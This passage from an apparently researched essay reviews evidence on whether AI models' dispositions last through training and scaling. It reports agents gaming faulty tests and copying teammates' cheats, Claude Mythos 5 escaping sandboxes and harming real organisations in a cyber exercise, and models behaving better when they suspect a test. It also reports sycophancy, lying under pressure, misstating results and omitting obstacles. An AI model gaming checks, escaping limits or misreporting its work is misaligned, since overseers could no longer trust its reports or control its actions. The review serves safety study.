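| Rewards for harmless behaviour (Kutasov and colleagues) | Agreed with it | The advantage lasted |
| Profit in 2% of examples (Baines and colleagues) | Contradicted it | Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% |
| Rewards for hacking tests (Jose and Stastny) | Reinforced the link that the documents tried to break | No protection |
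| Rewards for mathematics, coding and reasoning (OpenAI) | Mostly unrelated | Little difference on realistic tests |
| Coding examples (Seawell and colleagues) | Unrelated | No significant loss of compassion |
| Chemistry examples (Minder and colleagues) | Unrelated | Values weakened, but the lead of early training lasted |

Kutasov and colleagues chose reinforcement learning tasks that were likely to reduce misconduct. Models that got the same rewards but not the documents did worse, so the documents contributed something. But the experiment doesn't show that the benefit would survive rewards for misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack where the training encourages it.

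The results are less consistent when later training is unrelated to the disposition. This may be partly because of timing, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they added documents to models already trained as assistants, whereas Tice and colleagues started from models that were not. Whether the later training used examples or rewards doesn't explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence more than examples did, but in one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, ordinary examples eroded compassion and reinforcement learning did not.

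Rewards can also create a lasting disposition. In the OpenAI experiment that rewarded beneficial traits directly, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This fits the idea that continuing feedback helps when it follows the target. None of these experiments compared raters who could check the facts with raters who could only read the answers, so the prediction about raters remains untested.

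### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also start to misbehave without any further training. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of AI agents that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The checking program accepted the result, and the platform automatically added it to a shared library of proofs. Other agents found the cheat when they searched the library for useful techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

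Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. It is hard to measure influence from incidents like this because the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a task they couldn't complete.

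Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, in which code that passed the tests was marked as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even before anyone had submitted work, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

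Many agents still cheated after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized its author reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

An agent that reads a cheat in the shared file may take its label as a sign that cheating is permitted, and can learn from the code how to do it. Vaid found evidence of both effects. Agents copied identical code more often when it was labeled "accepted", and many mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. The method evidently mattered too, since a rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. A reviewer who leaves rejected cheats in the file may therefore still be teaching agents how to cheat.

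Honest agents could reduce cheating if they warned their teammates early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the file left the cheat unlabelled, and 82 percent cheated when the file labelled it as accepted. In another experiment with one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the file had no labels. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited the share after three rounds to 12 percent.

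These results support the prediction that approval strengthens whatever it rewards, even when the approver can't detect the target. The automatic check tested whether code passed the tests, but not whether it was correct. The weak effect of rejection is harder to explain by approval alone and suggests that other agents can change a model's behaviour just by showing it a new option.

Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This isn't enough to credit Anthropic's training in general, because Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the experiments don't measure how readily other kinds of misconduct spread.

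The influence was strong but mostly short-lived. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models' weights had not changed, so each new conversation began with the original dispositions. The effect might last longer if a company trained its next model on work that the agents' own checks had accepted, but Vaid did not test this.

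## The same dispositions in successively more capable models

Most experiments on midtraining or on cheating among agents compare models of about the same ability, so they can't show whether a disposition persists as models become more capable. Testing this requires measuring the same disposition in weaker and stronger models. Some studies compare small and large models from the same family, whose training was broadly similar. Others compare successive releases, such as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ in training as well as in ability.

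### More consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether larger models have more stable preferences by having models choose between pairs of outcomes. One sign of unstable preferences is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. Cycles became much rarer as models grew, falling below 1 percent in the largest.

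Larger models also had stronger preferences, and rewording a comparison changed those preferences less. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number and assumes the model picks the higher one, predicted the choices of large models better than those of small models.

Large models therefore seem more likely to have lasting dispositions, but not necessarily the same ones as related smaller models. Two models could each rank outcomes without any cycles but in opposite orders. These choices were also hypothetical, and a model's stated choices may not match its behavior. For example, Baines and colleagues' dispatcher still endorsed its charter after it had begun to hire by price.

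### Random and systematic mistakes

A drive that misfires produces systematic errors, because the same trigger leads to the same wrong choice each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic in this sense. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if every mistake is the same and 1 if the mistakes are entirely random.

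Error-incoherence can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.06 for each. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.12, but error-incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. As the models grew, their mistakes became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They also trained small networks of various sizes to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

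If the same is true of dispositions, a more capable model that fails at a hard task may be more likely to blunder than to pursue a wrong goal. But the tasks had clear right answers, which training rewarded. Hägele and colleagues warn that when developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model's errors should become mostly systematic, because its other errors shrink towards zero. Sweet taste is an example, since a better learner only gets better at finding sweetness. For open-ended questions about AI safety, the researchers could measure how much a model's answers varied but not how biased they were, because there was no agreed right answer.

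### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is one of the few dispositions that researchers have measured at many model sizes. In 2023 Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). But in *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which had small models score pictures of fantasy characters, sycophancy fell steeply with size, with a correlation of −0.96 with the logarithm of parameter count. The reported *p*-value of 0.002 implies that only six models contributed, so the result could depend heavily on which six were used.

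Differences in what the user is wrong about might explain some of the conflict. A larger model can recall more facts and identify more in a picture, which gives it grounds to disagree. It has no such grounds on matters of opinion, and it may be better at predicting what the user thinks.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured sycophancy in five Qwen models from three generations. Higher numbers mean stronger resistance.

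| Generation | Parameters | Resistance to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 13.72 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 19.34 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13.09 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 2.59 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 6.42 |

The paper concludes that larger models resist more strongly, which holds within each generation that has two sizes. Doubling the size added 3.8 points in Qwen3.5 and 5.6 in Qwen2.5. However, changing the generation at a fixed size made more difference, since the two models with 4 billion parameters differ by 6.7 points, and the newer one is more sycophantic. Similarly, *SyPS* (2026) found that the largest model it tested, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive to social cues in a prompt, but that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

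The amount of preference data used in training, meaning pairs of answers marked to show which is better, could produce such differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy increased with the number of pairs. A model needed at least 75,000 pairs to become as sycophantic as one trained on the full dataset, but removing over 70 percent of the dataset made no difference. If a developer used more preference data for its next model, sycophancy could rise without any gain in capability.

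A weak model may also fail to show a fault only because it lacks the ability the fault requires. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested models on 100 hard mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-3.5 never gave in to the hint, while the far more capable GPT-5.1 did so 8 percent of the time. According to the paper, a model must be fairly good at mathematics to invent a plausible route to a wrong answer. On easier problems GPT-3.5 gave in 24 to 32 percent of the time, so it was already sycophantic. Testing only on the hard problems would have suggested that the disposition first appeared in the newer model.

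### From one release to the next

The largest recent change between releases was in how often a model reached outside its *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. In Anthropic's tests, which use a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also describes the newer model as more skilled and less inclined to escape.

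Mythos 5.2 is clearly more capable than Mythos 5. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged it substantially more capable than even the intermediate version, 5.1, on tasks whose results can be checked. So capability gains don't always make conduct worse. But they don't seem to have caused the improvement either, because Claude Opus 5.5, released between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, already had a rate of 3.3 percent.

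Mythos 5 was also an unusually bad starting point, so almost any successor would have looked better. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave it a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

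Other dispositions have changed less, or for the worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when a developer instructed it to assert something it knew to be false.

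OpenAI's models show a similar mixture. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its permissions, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is better evidence than a rise in refusals would have been, because a model can trivially become safer by refusing everything.

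*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI, extra instructions in its coding tool greatly reduce these omissions. Perhaps a more capable model finds another way to finish the job and treats the missing file as unimportant. "Trustworthy" is too broad a label for a disposition if a model can get better at staying within bounds while getting worse at reporting problems.

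None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of capability, because developers change the training each time. They have good reason to work hardest on whatever went wrong in the last model, so a fall from 39 to 3.1 percent might reflect a targeted fix. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the new system card's summary of the training and earlier ones. There is also no control model, so nobody can calculate retention.

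An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarified which alignment tests the company had built only after training the model. This is useful to know because developers can't have trained a model on a test that didn't exist yet, though they may have trained it on something similar.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a pre-release trial, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Transformer had already questioned GPT-6 Astra's good results for this reason.

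Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced an important choice. According to figures collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026), signs of this appeared in 32 percent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even in which direction.

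A low average rate of misbehavior can't by itself rule out a high rate when the model doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of scenarios and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaved in 78 percent of the remaining scenarios, its overall rate would be 0.04 × 0.78, or about 3.1 percent, the same as Mythos 5.2's rate in the weakened sandbox. There is no evidence that the true figure is anywhere near 78 percent. The 96 percent comes from a different test, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is.

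One small experiment measured the effect directly. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.)

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
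|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor with or without the sentence about the benchmark, so some of the improvement didn't depend on that sentence. But the gap between the models was 23 points without it and 46 points with it. A developer whose tests are recognizable as tests could therefore see twice as much improvement as one whose tests look like ordinary work.

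Peralice calls the results very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work. The sentence might also have worked as a hint about how to behave, in which case Fable 5.2 may just be better at taking hints. And Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the sentence, so its rate in ordinary use may not be 34 percent.

Suspecting a simulation doesn't always make a model behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar problems in models from other companies.

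The belief that a situation isn't real can accompany either good or bad behaviour, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, because a model that behaves well only in tests would produce it as often as one that behaves well everywhere.

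XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models after Mythos 5 behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated. Peralice's figures suggest that both could be true. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its safety case is limited partly because evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and because models' propensities might change suddenly with scale.

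### The missing measurement

None of these series sorts dispositions by abstractness, learning after training, continuing feedback or dependence on surface cues. Researchers chose sycophancy because it is a common complaint, and developers report on whatever they consider most dangerous. Classifying the results afterwards is unreliable. Compliance with a fairly concrete rule, keeping out of files beyond a sandbox, improved enormously, while honesty under pressure, which is abstract, got worse in Mythos 5.1, but those changes occurred in different models with different training. Within Opus 5.5, conduct improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance, and neither subject is obviously more abstract than the other.

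The closest thing to evidence about any of the four features concerns surface cues. On Peralice's wider set of tasks with built-in temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Yet Fable sometimes misdescribed the numbers in its own solutions, and it exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming task. Peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, Fable may have learned to avoid shortcuts that look like traps rather than to be honest in general. Its good behavior would then depend on whether it perceives a trap, and ordinary honesty tests would overestimate its honesty.

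The evidence lacks measurements of how well models of several sizes retain dispositions that differ in only one feature. The factorial experiment proposed earlier would provide them, but every model should also do some tasks that it can't easily distinguish from ordinary work. Otherwise, differences in the models' suspicion of being tested could be mistaken for differences in retention.

A cheaper study could use results that developers already have. People who had not seen the scores could rate each disposition in a system card on the four features, and researchers could then check whether the ratings predict which dispositions improved from one release to the next. Developers would have to disclose which dispositions they had tried to fix, because otherwise a feature might seem to help dispositions improve only because developers had worked harder on those that had it.

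Records of real use would reduce the problem of suspicion, but serious misconduct is rare in them. Anthropic reported that one kind of unwanted action by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. Suppose one model misbehaves in 0.01 percent of outputs and its successor in half as many. Researchers would need about 470,000 outputs from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A large AI company's models produce far more than that, so the main obstacle is reliably recognizing the misconduct among ordinary outputs.
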